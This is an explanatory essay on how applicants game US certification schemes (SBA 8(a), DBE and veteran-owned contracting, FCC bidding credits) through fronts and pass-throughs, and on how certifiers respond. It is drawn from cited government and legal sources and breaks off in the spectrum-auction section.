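# How certification schemes respond to nominal compliance, and whether AI safety labels would face it

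## What certification tests measure and how applicants meet them in name only

In a certification scheme, a body grants a status or label to applicants that meet its stated criteria. The status is usually worth money, because it opens reserved contracts to the holder, lowers a price, or lets the holder put a trusted mark on a product. Governments, industry associations and private companies all run such schemes. The certifying body can seldom observe the fact it cares about directly, so it checks something close to that fact, and some applicants pass the check even though the fact isn't true of them.

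Keith Hedman, a security contractor in Arlington, Virginia, met a certification test in name only for eight years. In 2001 his company, Protection Strategies, Inc., entered the Section 8(a) program, through which the federal Small Business Administration (SBA) sets contracts aside for disadvantaged small firms. It qualified through its listed president, an African-American woman. When she left in 2003, Hedman became the sole owner and the company no longer qualified. He then created a second company, Security Assistance Corporation. According to the Justice Department, he and an employee named Dawn Hamilton agreed that she would be its figurehead owner because of her Portuguese heritage and history of social disadvantage. They told the SBA that Hamilton had founded the company and was its only manager, and the SBA certified it in 2004. Hedman still directed its money, staff and contracts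 and controlled its bank accounts, according to the Justice Department's *Security Contractors Plead Guilty in Virginia to Illegally Obtaining $31 Million*. Forged signatures helped make it look as if Hamilton was in charge. The company looked real enough from outside that Hamilton named it as the organization she represented in *Witness Disclosure Statement*, a form for people testifying before the House Committee on Small Business. Hedman and Hamilton pleaded guilty to major government fraud in 2013, and a judge sentenced Hamilton to four years in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Security Contractor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

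Contracting programs of this kind commonly set the ownership threshold at 51 percent. A firm that does not qualify can give 51 percent of a company's shares to a person who does, while keeping every decision for itself. The aim of the SBA's test was for contracts to reach businesses that disadvantaged people own and run. The criterion is what a certifier checks, which in this case was an application, a named owner and a signed review each year. Nominal compliance means meeting the wording of the criterion while missing the aim.

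Applicants usually meet a test in name only through an arranged affiliation, a tie of ownership, partnership or membership that they create or hide in order to pass. Hedman created Hamilton's tie to the new company and hid his old company's tie to it. When a competitor protested to the SBA that the two firms were improperly affiliated, the conspirators lied to defeat the protest. Hamilton and her company were a front, meaning a person or firm that holds the qualifying status in name while someone else controls the business.

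In a pass-through, by contrast, the qualifying firm may be entirely genuine, but it wins a contract and hands most of the work and money to a firm that does not qualify. The law firm Troutman (2015) described pass-throughs of building supplies under the Disadvantaged Business Enterprise (DBE) program, which steers part of the spending on federally funded transport projects to small firms with disadvantaged owners. The contractor gives the DBE all the details of a purchase. The DBE copies them onto its own letterhead and sends the order to an ordinary supplier, who delivers straight to the building site and bills the DBE. The DBE adds a fee, often two or three percent, and bills the contractor. Once the contractor pays, the DBE keeps the fee and forwards the rest, and the contractor claims credit for using a disadvantaged firm. *The Real Cost of DBE Fraud* (McVicker, 2016), a presentation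 by a senior investigator at the Department of Transportation, describes an arrangement that lasted 15 years, in which a Pennsylvania maker of bridge beams ran 339 projects through one DBE.

### Why certifiers rely on what applicants report

Checking each applicant takes a lot of work. The eCFR's *Participation by Disadvantaged Business Enterprises in Department of Transportation Financial Assistance Programs* (2025), the government's online text of the DBE rules, lists what a certifier has to do. It must visit the main office, in person or by video, record an interview with the owner and key staff, and visit a job site if there is one. It must also review bylaws, stock ledgers, loan agreements, bank signature cards, payroll records and three years of tax returns. It has 90 days to decide after receiving a complete file, and can normally extend that once by up to 30 days. Wisconsin alone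 had nearly 1,300 active DBE firms in October 2025, according to *Wisconsin expands recertification process for DBE firms* (Duran, 2026). The state is now reviewing them again because the federal government revoked certifications nationwide when it dropped race and sex as grounds for disadvantage.

Speed is a second reason. A firm wants its status before the next bid closes, and a public body that takes a year over each file will have few certified firms to buy from. The DBE rules therefore save time where they can. When a firm already certified in its home state applies in another, the second state has ten business days to confirm the home state's listing and must then certify the firm without further inquiry, so any mistake the home state made carries over.

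Some facts are known only to the applicant. Under the 2025 revision, each owner must write a personal narrative describing specific hardships, barriers and denied opportunities, and the economic harm that followed. The owner must also submit a net worth statement, but a certifier will often have no independent way to confirm why a bank refused a loan years ago. Private agreements are just as hard to detect. In one example in the rules, an owner invests a large sum and shows a check drawn on an account that she alone holds. Her documents are all authentic, but she doesn't disclose that her brother-in-law lent her the money and expects it back.

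Certifiers have four main ways of dealing with this. The lightest is self-certification, where the applicant declares that it meets the criteria and nobody checks before the status takes effect. According to GSA OIG, the inspector general's office at the federal government's central purchasing agency, the Air Force awarded one task order based on what QuarterLine had said about itself, including that it was a woman-owned small business. The government later alleged that this claim was false. QuarterLine and a second company settled for $3.9 million without admitting liability, and the matter came out in connection with a whistleblower's lawsuit. The U.S. Department of Transportation was also wary of such declarations. It let certifiers of disadvantaged business enterprises accept the Small Business Administration's certifications instead of doing their own review, but not certifications that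 rested on a firm's self-certification.

Document review, the next step up, catches applicants who have not read the criteria and those whose papers contradict each other. It is weaker against a front, because the parties have prepared the papers to pass review. Hamilton, for example, signed the SBA's annual reviews.

A site visit adds evidence of how the owner and the firm behave. An interviewer can ask the owner how she priced her last bid, and can notice if someone else answers. McVicker lists ten warning signs of DBE fraud, among them an owner without the background or equipment for the work, an owner who never appears at the job site, vehicles with a company name hidden under paint or a magnetic sign, and employees who move back and forth between two payrolls. Several of these signs exist only once a contract is under way, so a certifier who visits a new firm before its first job cannot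 see them.

That leaves audits after the award, when there is a record of who did the work and where the money went. DBE certifiers may review a firm at intervals of two years or more and may visit unannounced. The firm must file a new declaration every year and report material changes within 30 days. How much of this happens depends on staff and money. The National Law Review reported that a 2013 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that state agencies did not always adequately verify eligibility even when first certifying a firm.

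The DBE program combines all of these except pure self-certification. It is a third-party certification, in which a body other than the applicant checks the criteria before granting the status. A certifier deciding whether a firm is eligible may not consider whether the firm does useful work on its contracts. The agency paying for the project decides that, and it must refuse credit if the firm is merely an extra participant through which funds pass. The agency must presume this if the firm performs less than 30 percent of its contract's cost with its own workforce, although the firm can rebut the presumption. A genuine firm that rents out its name as a pass-through will therefore pass the eligibility test honestly, and only the agency overseeing the contract can object.

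### Owning a company and running it

A front separates legal control, which is a majority of shares or votes, from de facto control, which is the power to decide in practice. In most small companies the same person has both, so shareholding is a reasonable thing to check.

The Disadvantaged Business Enterprise (DBE) rules cover both legal form and actual control. Legally, disadvantaged owners must hold at least 51 percent of each class of ownership, occupy the highest office and control the board's votes, and the bylaws may not require them to get anyone else's consent for ordinary business. Under the eCFR text, such an owner must also be the "ultimate decision maker in fact", whatever the company's formal arrangements. She may delegate if she alone can fire the people she delegates to. Nobody outside the qualifying group may sign substantial contracts or make unusual payments without her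 consent. Nor may anyone outside the group hold power equal to hers, considering all the circumstances.

A certifier can quickly check legal control in a stock ledger but has to infer de facto control from behavior, and the people who see that behavior best often have a reason to conceal it. In a Dayton, Ohio, case settled in 2013, Sherif Aziz presented himself as owner and president of a testing firm, TesTech. *Ohio DBE Agrees to $2.88 Million Civil Settlement* reports that federal investigators concluded the actual owners were two developers, David and Sheri Oakes.

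Legal control still matters because a majority holder can in principle call a meeting and remove whoever has been running the firm, which should restrain a non-qualifying partner. But it restrains him only if the majority holder is free to act, and she is unlikely to vote him out if she owes him her salary, her capital or her place in the business.

Ownership can also thin out while legal control stays intact. Suppose that qualifying owners hold 60 percent of a parent company, and the parent holds 51 percent of a subsidiary that applies for certification. The owners can outvote everyone else at the parent, and the parent can outvote everyone else at the subsidiary, so there is a majority at each level. Their actual stake in the subsidiary is the product of the two shares:

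0.60 × 0.51 = 0.306, or about 31 percent.

Other people own the remaining 69 percent and would receive that share of the profits. The DBE rules attribute the parent's stake to the individuals who own the parent, so the subsidiary fails. The same multiplication determines the outcome in the rules' other examples, assuming each firm meets the remaining requirements.

| Owners' share of parent | Parent's share of subsidiary | Owners' share of subsidiary | Result |
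|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | Eligible |
| 100% | 51% | 51% | Eligible |
| 80% | 70% | 56% | Eligible |
| 60% | 51% | about 31% | Not eligible |

A parent that holds only 51 percent of the applicant therefore helps only if the qualifying owners hold all of the parent. The rules also allow no more than one company between the individuals and the applicant. In a further example, the owners' indirect stake comes to 52 percent, but the subsidiary fails because somebody else controls it. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Other Rules Affecting Certification* has nearly the same examples for the state's program, which also covers veteran-owned firms.

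The federal government first proposed to keep a simpler rule refusing any firm that another company owns, but it later made an exception for holding companies. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Section 26.73 What Are Other Rules Affecting Certification?* explains why. A commenter objected that holding companies are a normal tool for raising finance and planning taxes, and the department agreed that a program meant to put disadvantaged owners on a level footing should not deny them a tool that other businesses use. The exception applied only if the structure did not dilute real ownership below 51 percent or help anyone evade the other requirements.

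### Lies, arrangements and ordinary partnerships

People who write about how applicants game certification tests often conflate three situations. An applicant may state something false, it may truthfully describe an arrangement it made in order to pass, or it may have an ordinary business relationship that happens to qualify or to resemble a front.

Hamilton lied when she claimed to have founded and managed her company, and not disclosing the brother-in-law's loan is also a lie. Lies can be hard to detect, but once a certifier learns the missing fact, the decision is easy. Under the DBE rules, a firm that gives false information to obtain certification is disqualified, and fraud can also lead to debarment and prosecution.

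A suspicious certifier can also mistake an ordinary partnership for a front. The legal blog Inside Government Contracts described an SBA decision about DGI, a firm owned by the daughter of DESA's owner. The two companies appeared on each other's social media pages, DESA's website listed the daughter among its leaders, and DESA paid her between $7,000 and $10,000 a year. The SBA inferred that she could not really control DGI. Its own appeals office rejected the inference in a sharply worded decision. Relatives go into the same trade and mention each other online, and none of those facts showed who made DGI's decisions.

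Legal form also doesn't distinguish sham partnerships from genuine ones. In June 2026 two contractors, Broadway and Cornerstone, and two of their executives agreed to pay $21.3 million over allegations that they had used veteran-owned and other small firms as pass-throughs. The National Law Review's *DOJ's Recent Small Business Administration FCA Settlement Highlights Risks for Contractors* notes that the deals were teaming agreements, joint ventures and mentor-protégé relationships, which honest firms also use. The terms were more revealing than the legal form, since Broadway and Cornerstone staff priced the bids and largely controlled the projects, while the small firms received fixed payments of roughly one to three percent, according to The Washington Times (2026).

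Of the three, a true statement about an arrangement made for the test is the hardest for a certifier to deal with, partly because the rules invite such arrangements. For example, a couple might invest joint savings in the wife's company, half each. Her half falls short of 51 percent, but under the DBE rules she can claim 51 percent if her husband formally transfers enough of his half to her. If the transfer is a gift, he must also have no part in the firm. More generally, an applicant may change its ownership terms, amend its bylaws or add investment until the certifier decides, and the certifier may point out a defect and give the applicant time to fix it. This flexibility is reasonable because a firm whose lawyer drafted a clumsy quorum clause should be able to correct it, and an owner who takes real charge of a business in order to qualify has done what the program was meant to encourage.

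The motive therefore doesn't determine eligibility. Under the rules, certifiers must judge transactions by substance over form, and must not assume that a late correction is either successful or abusive. When an agency reviews a contract, it must look at similar transactions, especially those without a DBE, to see whether the middleman would normally be there. A certifier reviewing share ownership has no such comparison, because it cannot see how the same company would have divided its shares without the program. It must also decide on the evidence it has at the time, before the new majority owner has had much occasion to overrule anyone. If a review two years later suggests that she never did, the certifier must prove that the company is ineligible, although the company had to prove its eligibility when it applied.

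## Veteran-owned and disadvantaged firms in United States federal contracting

Federal agencies in the United States can reserve a contract for one class of small firm. In a set-aside, only firms in that class may bid. In a sole-source award, the agency negotiates with a single firm without competition. The 8(a) program, which Keith Hedman exploited through a figurehead owner, reserves contracts for small firms owned by socially and economically disadvantaged people. In 2003 Congress added a similar program for small businesses owned and controlled by service-disabled veterans, people whose military service caused or worsened a disability.

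The status also has value outside the reserved contracts. Congress sets a target, now 5 percent, for the share of federal contract money that should go to disabled veterans' firms, and an agency that misses its own target must file a plan to improve. According to Venable's *Are You One of the 20,000 Self-Certified Service-Disabled Veteran-Owned Small Businesses?*, a law firm's guide for contractors, a large contractor with a federal contract above $750,000 must also have a plan with percentage goals for using small subcontractors, and failing to comply with the plan is a material breach of contract. A buyer short of its target therefore has a reason to accept a qualifying firm without examining it closely.

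For a firm to qualify, one or more disabled veterans must own at least 51 percent of it and control it, including its daily operations. The firm must also be small by the standard for its industry, usually a cap on average annual receipts or on the number of employees. The 8(a) program adds caps on the owner's net worth, income and assets, and the SBA certifies each participant. For most of its history, the veteran program had no such certification. The owner ticked a box in the government's contractor registry, and most agencies accepted the claim without checking it.

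### Ten firms that investigators picked

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, looked for abuse of that system in *Service-Disabled Veteran-Owned Small Business Program* (2009). GAO investigators reviewed contract awards and bid protests going back to 2003, read complaints to a fraud hotline, and asked for tips on veterans' websites. They received more than 100 allegations. From this material they picked ten cases, based on the evidence in each complaint and whether the firm held several contracts. They then interviewed owners and examined tax returns and business filings. All ten firms were ineligible, and together they had received roughly $100 million in veteran contracts.

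The investigators picked these ten cases because they already looked suspicious, so the cases cannot give a rate of fraud, and GAO warned against projecting the results onto the program's other firms. The cases do show which criteria the firms failed and how they got past them.

One firm failed the basic requirement that its majority owner be a disabled veteran. The owner of the firm, a maintenance company in North Las Vegas, first applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for disability compensation in May 2006. That month, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) invited bids to maintain trailers for victims of Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. VA asked for evidence of the disability, got no reply and denied the claim in December. The company had meanwhile declared itself a disabled veteran's business, and it collected about $7.5 million before FEMA ended the work. VA's records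 would have settled the question, but contracting officers had no access to them and no duty to check.

A San Diego firm was far too large to qualify as a small business, since agencies had committed about $171 million to it over seven fiscal years. It staffed its veteran joint ventures with its own employees.

Five others failed the control requirement because the disabled veteran involved did not run the business. The largest, a Pennsylvania construction firm with $39.4 million in VA contracts, had a veteran owner who was running a restaurant more than 80 miles away when VA awarded the contract. A construction company at the same address as the firm managed the projects and did the work. The veteran at a Massachusetts construction firm was a computer specialist who worked from home on other jobs. He drew no salary from the firm that used his veteran status, and he received less in distributions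 than a partner who owned 10 percent.

A New Jersey case shows that a firm can pass a paper test of ownership without changing how it is run. After a bid protest, in which a rival or other interested party challenges an award, the SBA ruled the firm ineligible because the veteran owned less than 51 percent. The firm submitted revised paperwork and the SBA reversed its ruling. GAO later found that the veteran had a full-time job with the state of New Jersey and did not manage the firm day to day. The 49 percent owner, who was not a disabled veteran, had five other construction companies at the same address.

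The remaining three firms were pass-throughs. A firm in Chico, California, with two owners and three employees won 21 veteran contracts in nine states. One owner told investigators that the firm searched the government's listings for veteran set-asides, found a subcontractor able to do the job, and took over enough of the subcontractor's payroll to meet the required percentage of work. On a $3.5 million contract to clean a VA hospital, every cleaner came from a European corporation with almost $12 billion in annual revenue.

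Site visits did not always help, because a firm that was warned could prepare for them. A Texas septic-tank company had been using a veteran's firm to win Army work until the SBA disqualified the arrangement in 2008. The company then found another veteran, one of its former employees, and won a contract worth up to $3 million at Fort Irwin in California. The veteran worked three days a week at his brother's bar in Illinois, 1,800 miles from the site. GAO planned an unannounced inspection, but an Army contracting officer warned the firm. The veteran met the investigators beside a service truck with his company's logo, which the Texas company had registered in his name that day. The portable toilets still carried the Texas company's name and telephone number.

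Contracting officials sometimes knew that a veteran's firm would do little of the work. At MacDill Air Force Base in Florida, officials awarded a furniture contract of about $900,000 to a telecommunications worker on the base whose firm had no employees. He passed it to a dealer where his wife worked, and the dealer passed it to the manufacturer. The officials told GAO that they had expected him to do little, and the base's director of contracting estimated that 90 percent of veteran contracts were pass-throughs. His figure was a guess, but it suggests that he saw nothing unusual in the arrangement. At the time, the government as a whole had never met its annual target of 3 percent for veteran contracts.

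The penalties were light. The SBA had already ruled four of the ten firms ineligible in bid protests, but agencies did not have to cancel the contracts, and nobody had suspended or debarred the firms. GAO later testified, under the same title, *Service-Disabled Veteran-Owned Small Business Program*, that the ten firms had received $100 million in new federal obligations by July 2011. Two were under suspension by then, and several were still declaring themselves eligible.

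### From the owner's word to a certificate

VA was the first agency to check firms' claims. A 2006 law required it to verify that veterans owned and controlled their firms before giving them reserved contracts, and it began taking applications in 2008. At first, its staff looked up the owner in VA's own database of disabled veterans and searched public lists of debarred companies. These checks would have stopped the Nevada firm but not the restaurant owner in Pennsylvania, who really was a disabled veteran.

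In 2011 VA's inspector general reviewed 42 randomly selected firms from the department's database and found 32 ineligible, including ten of the 14 that had passed VA's check. GAO's *Service-Disabled Veteran-Owned Small Business Program* (2012) reports that the inspector general concluded that the check had in effect let businesses certify themselves, and projected that VA was awarding $500 million a year to ineligible firms. Because the selection was random, these figures can support an estimate, unlike GAO's ten cases. But the sample was small and covered only one department under its weakest procedure. Some of the firms were also ineligible because of improper subcontracting, which no check of ownership would have revealed.

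Congress passed a stricter law in October 2010. In response, VA began reviewing company documents and visiting offices, sometimes unannounced. In April 2012, 3,717 of the 6,178 disabled veterans' firms that VA listed as eligible had still only been through the old check, and 134 of these had won $90 million in new reserved contracts over the previous four months. VA gave GAO at least seven different accounts of how many firms it had verified under each process. In June 2012, it extended the verification period from one year to two, which gave its staff time to catch up but also kept the weaker approvals valid for longer.

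The stricter check also covered only VA's own contracts, about 30 percent of the $10.8 billion that agencies awarded to disabled veterans' firms in fiscal year 2010. A firm that failed it could keep claiming the status in the contractor registry and sell to other agencies. GAO found one such firm, which received about $860,000 from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, and the Department of the Interior after VA had ruled it ineligible. The Defense Department's inspector general reported the same year that the military had awarded $340 million to firms that may have misstated their status. GAO had earlier suggested extending VA's verification to the whole government but now advised waiting until VA could show that the process worked.

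On January 1, 2023, a law that Congress had passed two years earlier moved certification to the SBA and applied it to contracts reserved for veteran-owned firms at every agency. The SBA's rule (2022) accepted VA's existing verifications for the rest of their three-year terms and allowed an extension of up to a year. Self-certified firms had a one-year grace period to apply. Starting January 1, 2024, every bidder for these contracts had to hold the SBA's certificate, according to Cooley's *SBA May Eliminate Self-Certification of SDVOSB Status for Federal Contracting* (2024).

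Self-certified firms could still count toward the percentage goals. An agency could count one that won an ordinary contract, and a large contractor could count one that it hired as a subcontractor. Several people who commented on the 2022 rule asked the SBA to end this too. The SBA declined at the time because its other programs allowed the same thing, but said it expected to phase the practice out after five years. But under a law of December 2023, only certified firms would count toward the goals from October 1, 2024. Firms that applied by December 22, 2024 could keep certifying themselves until the SBA decided their cases, while all others lost that option after that date. The SBA issued its rule implementing the law without the usual public comment, and according to Fox Rothschild's *SBA Will Eliminate SDVOSB Self-Certification October 1* (2024), it received no significant objection.

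In the Federal Register (2024), the SBA counted 20,408 firms that described themselves as disabled veterans' businesses but held no certificate. These firms were not necessarily making false claims, since a firm that had never wanted a reserved contract had little reason to apply for a certificate. The SBA expected about 70 percent of them, or 14,285, to apply now. It estimated that applying would take two hours and cost $250.96 per firm. Venable notes that contractors often dispute such estimates, and that the SBA aimed to decide each case in about 30 days. The state agencies that certify disadvantaged firms for transport projects can take three times as long. A quick procedure is easier on honest firms, but an application that takes two hours to complete will not provide much evidence about who makes a firm's decisions.

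### Who does the work

SBA certification makes it much harder for a firm to invent a disabled veteran owner, and somewhat harder to use a real one as a front. It doesn't prevent what the Chico firm did, which was to win the contract with a real veteran and pass the work to others. Such pass-throughs were already common among GAO's ten cases, so they were not a response to certification. But as the government made it harder to lie about who owned the firm, which had been the easier lie, it became more useful to lie about who did the work.

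Two rules govern it. The first limits subcontracting. In 2009 a qualifying firm had to bear between 15 and 50 percent of the cost of performance itself, depending on the type of work. The SBA's current regulations instead cap the share of the government's payment that the winning firm may pay to subcontractors without the same status. The cap is 50 percent for services, 85 percent for general construction and 75 percent for specialist trades such as roofing. The construction and trade caps exclude the cost of materials. Payments to another qualifying firm do not count toward the cap if that firm does the work itself.

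Suppose Alder, a certified veteran-owned firm, wins a $10 million contract to clean federal offices. Birch is a large cleaning corporation that does not qualify, and Cedar is another certified veteran-owned firm.

| How the $10 million is divided | Amount reaching Birch | Share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps $6 million of the work, Birch gets $4 million | $4 million | 40% | Within the limit |
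| Alder keeps $3 million, Birch gets $7 million | $7 million | 70% | $2 million over |
| Alder keeps $2.5 million, Cedar gets $3 million, Birch gets $4.5 million | $4.5 million | 45% | Within the limit |
| The same, but Cedar hands $1 million of its share to Birch | $5.5 million | 55% | $0.5 million over |

In the second row, Alder could be fined the excess or $500,000, whichever is greater, so the fine could be $2 million. In the third row, Alder does only a quarter of the work and still complies, because the program aims to get work to veterans' firms in general.

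Alder and Birch could get around the second row by moving cleaners who cost $2 million from Birch's payroll to Alder's for the length of the contract. Alder would then pay Birch $5 million, exactly half, although the same people would be cleaning the same floors under the same supervisors. The Chico owner described this method to GAO. A roofing venture in Idaho did something similar, sharing employees with a firm that did not qualify and adjusting the two payrolls to reach the required percentage. A limit on subcontracting is also a criterion that stands in for an aim, and firms can comply with it nominally.

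The second rule, the ostensible subcontractor rule, is harder to satisfy with bookkeeping. The SBA considers whether a subcontractor without the status will perform the contract's "primary and vital" requirements, or whether the winner depends on it to an unusual degree. SBA judges have treated it as a warning sign when the subcontractor holds the current contract but is ineligible to bid for the next one, or when the winner plans to take its managers and most of its workers from the subcontractor. Another warning sign is that the winner has no experience of its own and relies on the subcontractor's record to win, as the MacDill firm did when officials let it use the furniture dealer's past performance.

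If the SBA finds such a relationship, it treats the two companies as affiliates for that contract and adds their sizes together. Suppose Alder has average annual receipts of $4 million, Birch has $300 million, and the size limit for the cleaning contract is $22 million. Alder is well under the limit by itself, but the combined total is $304 million, so Alder is not a small business for this contract and loses it. Under a similar rule in the veteran program, such a relationship makes the winner ineligible even when size is not in dispute.

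Since 2023, however, the SBA has accepted that a firm is performing the primary and vital work on a set-aside for services, supplies or specialist construction if the firm can show that it will meet the subcontracting limit. This gives honest firms a clear test in place of a judgment they could not predict. But Alder might also pass both tests with its borrowed cleaners, unless someone proves that the transfer was a sham. For general construction, the SBA looks at who manages and supervises the project, since the winner may lawfully subcontract most of the construction work.

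The timing of checks weakens both the ostensible subcontractor rule and the limit on subcontracting. The SBA usually applies the first after a losing bidder protests, and it relies on the winner's final proposal, which was written to win the contract. Breaches of the second become clear only as the firm performs the work and pays its invoices. By then the losing bidders are no longer watching, and the people best placed to notice a breach work for the firm or its subcontractor.

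Two insiders exposed the pass-through scheme behind the $21.3 million settlement in June 2026 with Broadway Electric, its subsidiary Cornerstone Contracting and two executives. One insider was an Air Force veteran and the other an executive at a disabled veteran's firm, and they will share $3,674,250 of the settlement. According to the Department of Justice's *Government Contractor and Executives to Pay $21.3M to Resolve Fraud Scheme* (2026), the defendants admitted that their staff secured the bonding, chose the subcontractors, ran the payroll, wrote to federal agencies from the small firms' email domains and signed on their behalf. At least one veteran owner raised concerns about the rules on control, but the defendants made no material change.

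The small firms received fixed fees of roughly one to three percent of the contract's value. Even in general construction, where the subcontracting limit is loosest, qualifying firms must together keep 15 percent of the money, excluding materials. A firm that received three percent cannot have done 15 percent of the work. On a $10 million contract, its owner would have earned at most $300,000 for letting others use the firm's name and status.

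According to the government, the arrangements ran from about April 2017, when a veteran could self-certify to most agencies, to May 2025, 16 months after the certificate became compulsory for reserved contracts. If the partner firms held certificates by then, the certificates did not stop the scheme. Mondaq's *A Recent $21.3 Million Settlement To Resolve Alleged SDVOSB Fraud Scheme* reports that Broadway will pay $17,075,000, its chief executive $4 million and its president $225,000, and describes the settlement as by far the largest over veteran contracts since one of $48.5 million in 2022. The whistleblowers had also sued the small firms, but the government joined the case only against the larger companies and settled only with them. This makes those who took most of the money pay, but it leaves small-firm owners, who must agree before any pass-through can begin, with less to fear.

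### Room for investors

The SBA relaxed its test of control while the government was tightening the proof of status. Under its older rules for veterans, the SBA presumed in certain circumstances that somebody else controlled a firm, unless the firm could rebut the presumption. The other person might be the veteran's former employer, earn more than the veteran, provide critical financing or bonding, or run a similar business at the same address. GAO had found several of these circumstances in 2009. The Fort Irwin veteran was a former employee of the company behind him, and in three of the construction cases a related company shared the firm's address. After receiving 13 comments on the subject, the SBA turned the presumptions into a list of circumstances that may lead it to find outside control. It called this a "lighter approach" and said it balanced flexibility with integrity. The same rule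 let an outside investor hold a right of first refusal on commercially reasonable terms, meaning the first chance to buy the veteran's shares if the veteran sells.

In December 2024, the SBA published a further rule, on vetoes held by minority investors. An investor who can block a company's decisions but cannot force them has what the SBA calls negative control. If the investor can block the annual budget or the hiring of a manager, the majority owner is not really in charge. But investors commonly ask for narrower vetoes to stop the majority from destroying the value of their stake. The SBA's programs had treated these vetoes differently, so a firm could satisfy one program and fail another with the same bylaws. The 2024 rule standardized the decisions that an investor may block without the firm losing its status. They include admitting a new shareholder, selling or merging the company,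 dissolving it, and declaring bankruptcy.

Suppose a veteran owns 60 percent of a company and an investor has put in $2 million for the other 40 percent. Under the rule, the investor may block a sale or merger, but the veteran must still be able to choose which contracts to bid for, set prices, hire and fire, and spend the company's money without the investor's consent. Firms that could offer investors no protection would struggle to raise capital, and the contracts are supposed to help such firms grow.

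Together, the permitted vetoes leave a veteran few ways out of a bad partnership, because the veteran cannot bring in a second investor, sell the company or close it without the first investor's consent. If that investor also supplies the bonding and most of the customers, the veteran may follow the investor's instructions on bids and hiring, even though the bylaws leave those decisions entirely to the veteran. This doesn't make the rule a mistake. Stricter wording would have turned away firms with ordinary investors to catch a few fronts, and a careful front can leave the forbidden veto out of its bylaws and rely on the debt instead. But permitting these vetoes makes the examiner depend more on evidence of how the owners behave.

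### The audit of the 8(a) program

The SBA has since tried to gather such evidence on a large scale in the 8(a) program. It began an audit in June 2025, after a former contracting officer at the U.S. Agency for International Development and three company executives pleaded guilty in a decade-long bribery scheme involving more than $550 million in contracts. The audit first focused on large contracts and those with little competition over the previous 15 years, according to ExecutiveGov's *SBA Begins Process to Remove 628 Firms From 8(a) Program*. On December 5, 2025, the SBA expanded it to all roughly 4,300 participants. Federal News Network's *SBA proposes to terminate 154 companies from 8(a) program* (2026) reports that the agency asked each firm for 13 kinds of records, including three years of general ledgers, year-end bank statements and copies of current 8(a) contracts.

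The firms had until January 19, 2026, to submit what the SBA had asked for. Two days later the SBA sent suspension notices, and it announced that 1,091 firms had not done so. In February it began termination proceedings against 154 firms in Washington, D.C., and in March against 628 of the suspended firms. In October it announced that 689 firms had left the program and that it had referred them to GSA, which will audit contracts with a combined ceiling of about $5.5 billion.

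Most of the firms in these totals were missing paperwork. SBA (2026) describes the 628 as firms that "refused to comply," and its administrator, Kelly Loeffler, said that "if you have something to hide, you cannot do business with the federal government." A shell company with no real books would have trouble producing three years of ledgers, but so would a genuine firm with one part-time bookkeeper and six weeks over the winter holidays. The law firm Wiley, in *Sweeping 8(a) Audits Raise Enforcement Risks For Contractors* (2026), reports that some of the suspended firms had filed a day late or had run into problems with the SBA's website. The SBA kept its portal open for another month, according to Crowell's *8(a) Participants*, and the March list was 463 firms shorter than the January one, so many of the suspended firms may have been late rather than unwilling.

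According to SBA (2026), the 154 Washington firms exceeded the 8(a) program's limits on net worth, income or total assets, and had received nearly $1.3 billion in 8(a) contracts over four fiscal years. One reported assets of more than $35 million, over five times the limit. Another reported a net worth of at least $24 million, and its September 2021 statements showed that it was over the asset limit. If these figures are right, the firms failed the criteria as written, so they do not fit the pattern of nominal compliance. The SBA kept them in the program even though, in at least the examples it chose, their own filings showed that they were over the limits. The fault in such a case lies with the certifier for not applying its test, and a better test would not have helped.

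The audit has not yet proved a pass-through scheme at any of the firms it removed. The SBA justified the campaign largely by citing such schemes, which Loeffler said had become rife after "decades without oversight." But Legal 500's *SBA Refers 689 Former 8(a) Contractors To GSA For Fraud Audits* (2026) reports that the agency's stated grounds for the 689 removals were excess wealth and missing records, and that removal does not in itself establish fraud. GSA's auditors will now look for pass-throughs, false statements and improper awards, and may send their findings to the Justice Department. Until they report, the number of firms removed does not measure how many gamed the program.

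The SBA argues that nobody had audited the program in nearly 50 years, that the program had admitted more than 2,200 firms in the previous four years, and that each ineligible firm takes contracts from an honest one. The Hedman case lends some support to the complaint about oversight. Critics dispute the SBA's method and motive. Representative Nydia Velázquez, the senior Democrat on the House Small Business Committee, said that the agency was mischaracterizing the program and attacking its participants without transparency or accountability. One unnamed source told Federal News Network that many of the February terminations seemed to rest on miscalculations of the firms' finances. Another said that the SBA's suspension and termination letters came with a form for leaving the program voluntarily.

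In *SBA Suspends Over 1,000 8(a) Participants After Program-Wide Audit Data Request* (2026), the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims doubted whether failing to answer an audit request justifies suspension under the regulation the SBA used, and expected some firms to appeal. The regulation allows a suspension to protect the government's interests, for instance when information shows a clear lack of eligibility or a firm has made false statements.

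The records demand removes firms that do not answer and firms whose own accounts disqualify them, but it can miss a well-run front, which has an accountant and can answer on time. The contracts and ledgers can help auditors find such a front if they trace payments to subcontractors, as they would have to do with Alder and Birch. Tracing payments takes far longer than checking whether a file has arrived.

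The SBA changed another part of the 8(a) test during the same months, for reasons unrelated to gaming. The program used to presume that members of certain racial and ethnic groups were socially disadvantaged. In guidance of January 22, 2026, the agency called that presumption unconstitutional, and in June it proposed a rule under which individual owners could no longer qualify on group membership alone. According to ExecutiveGov's *SBA Taps GSA to Review Contracts of 689 Former 8(a) Firms*, the standards for firms owned by tribes and Alaska Native corporations would stay the same. Applicants now have to show that they have suffered discrimination, which under the guidance can include harm from affirmative action and diversity policies. Removing the presumption does not help establish whether the owners who relied on it were really running their companies. The SBA admitted only 65 new firms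 in 2025, but the drop does not show that the audit has deterred fraud, because the agency was changing its admission standards at the same time.

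## Small-business discounts in United States spectrum auctions

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) helps small firms with a discount instead of a reserved contract. It licenses companies to transmit on bands of radio frequencies, known as spectrum, and has awarded most licenses by auction since 1993. Congress told the agency to spread the licenses among many kinds of applicant, including small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or members of minority groups, and to prevent the "unjust enrichment" of anyone else. The FCC calls these favored bidders designated entities. They bid against everyone else, and the FCC then takes a percentage, called a bidding credit, off what they owe.

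In November 2014 the FCC opened Auction 97, an auction of 1,614 licenses. It offered a 15 percent credit to firms with less than $40 million in annual revenue and a 25 percent credit to firms with less than $15 million. The FCC averaged a bidder's revenue over the previous three years and added the revenue of any company that controlled the bidder, legally or in practice, to get its "attributable revenue". Unlike the programs for veterans and disadvantaged owners, the scheme did not require the small firm's own people to hold 51 percent, so an investor could own most of the firm as long as it did not control the firm.

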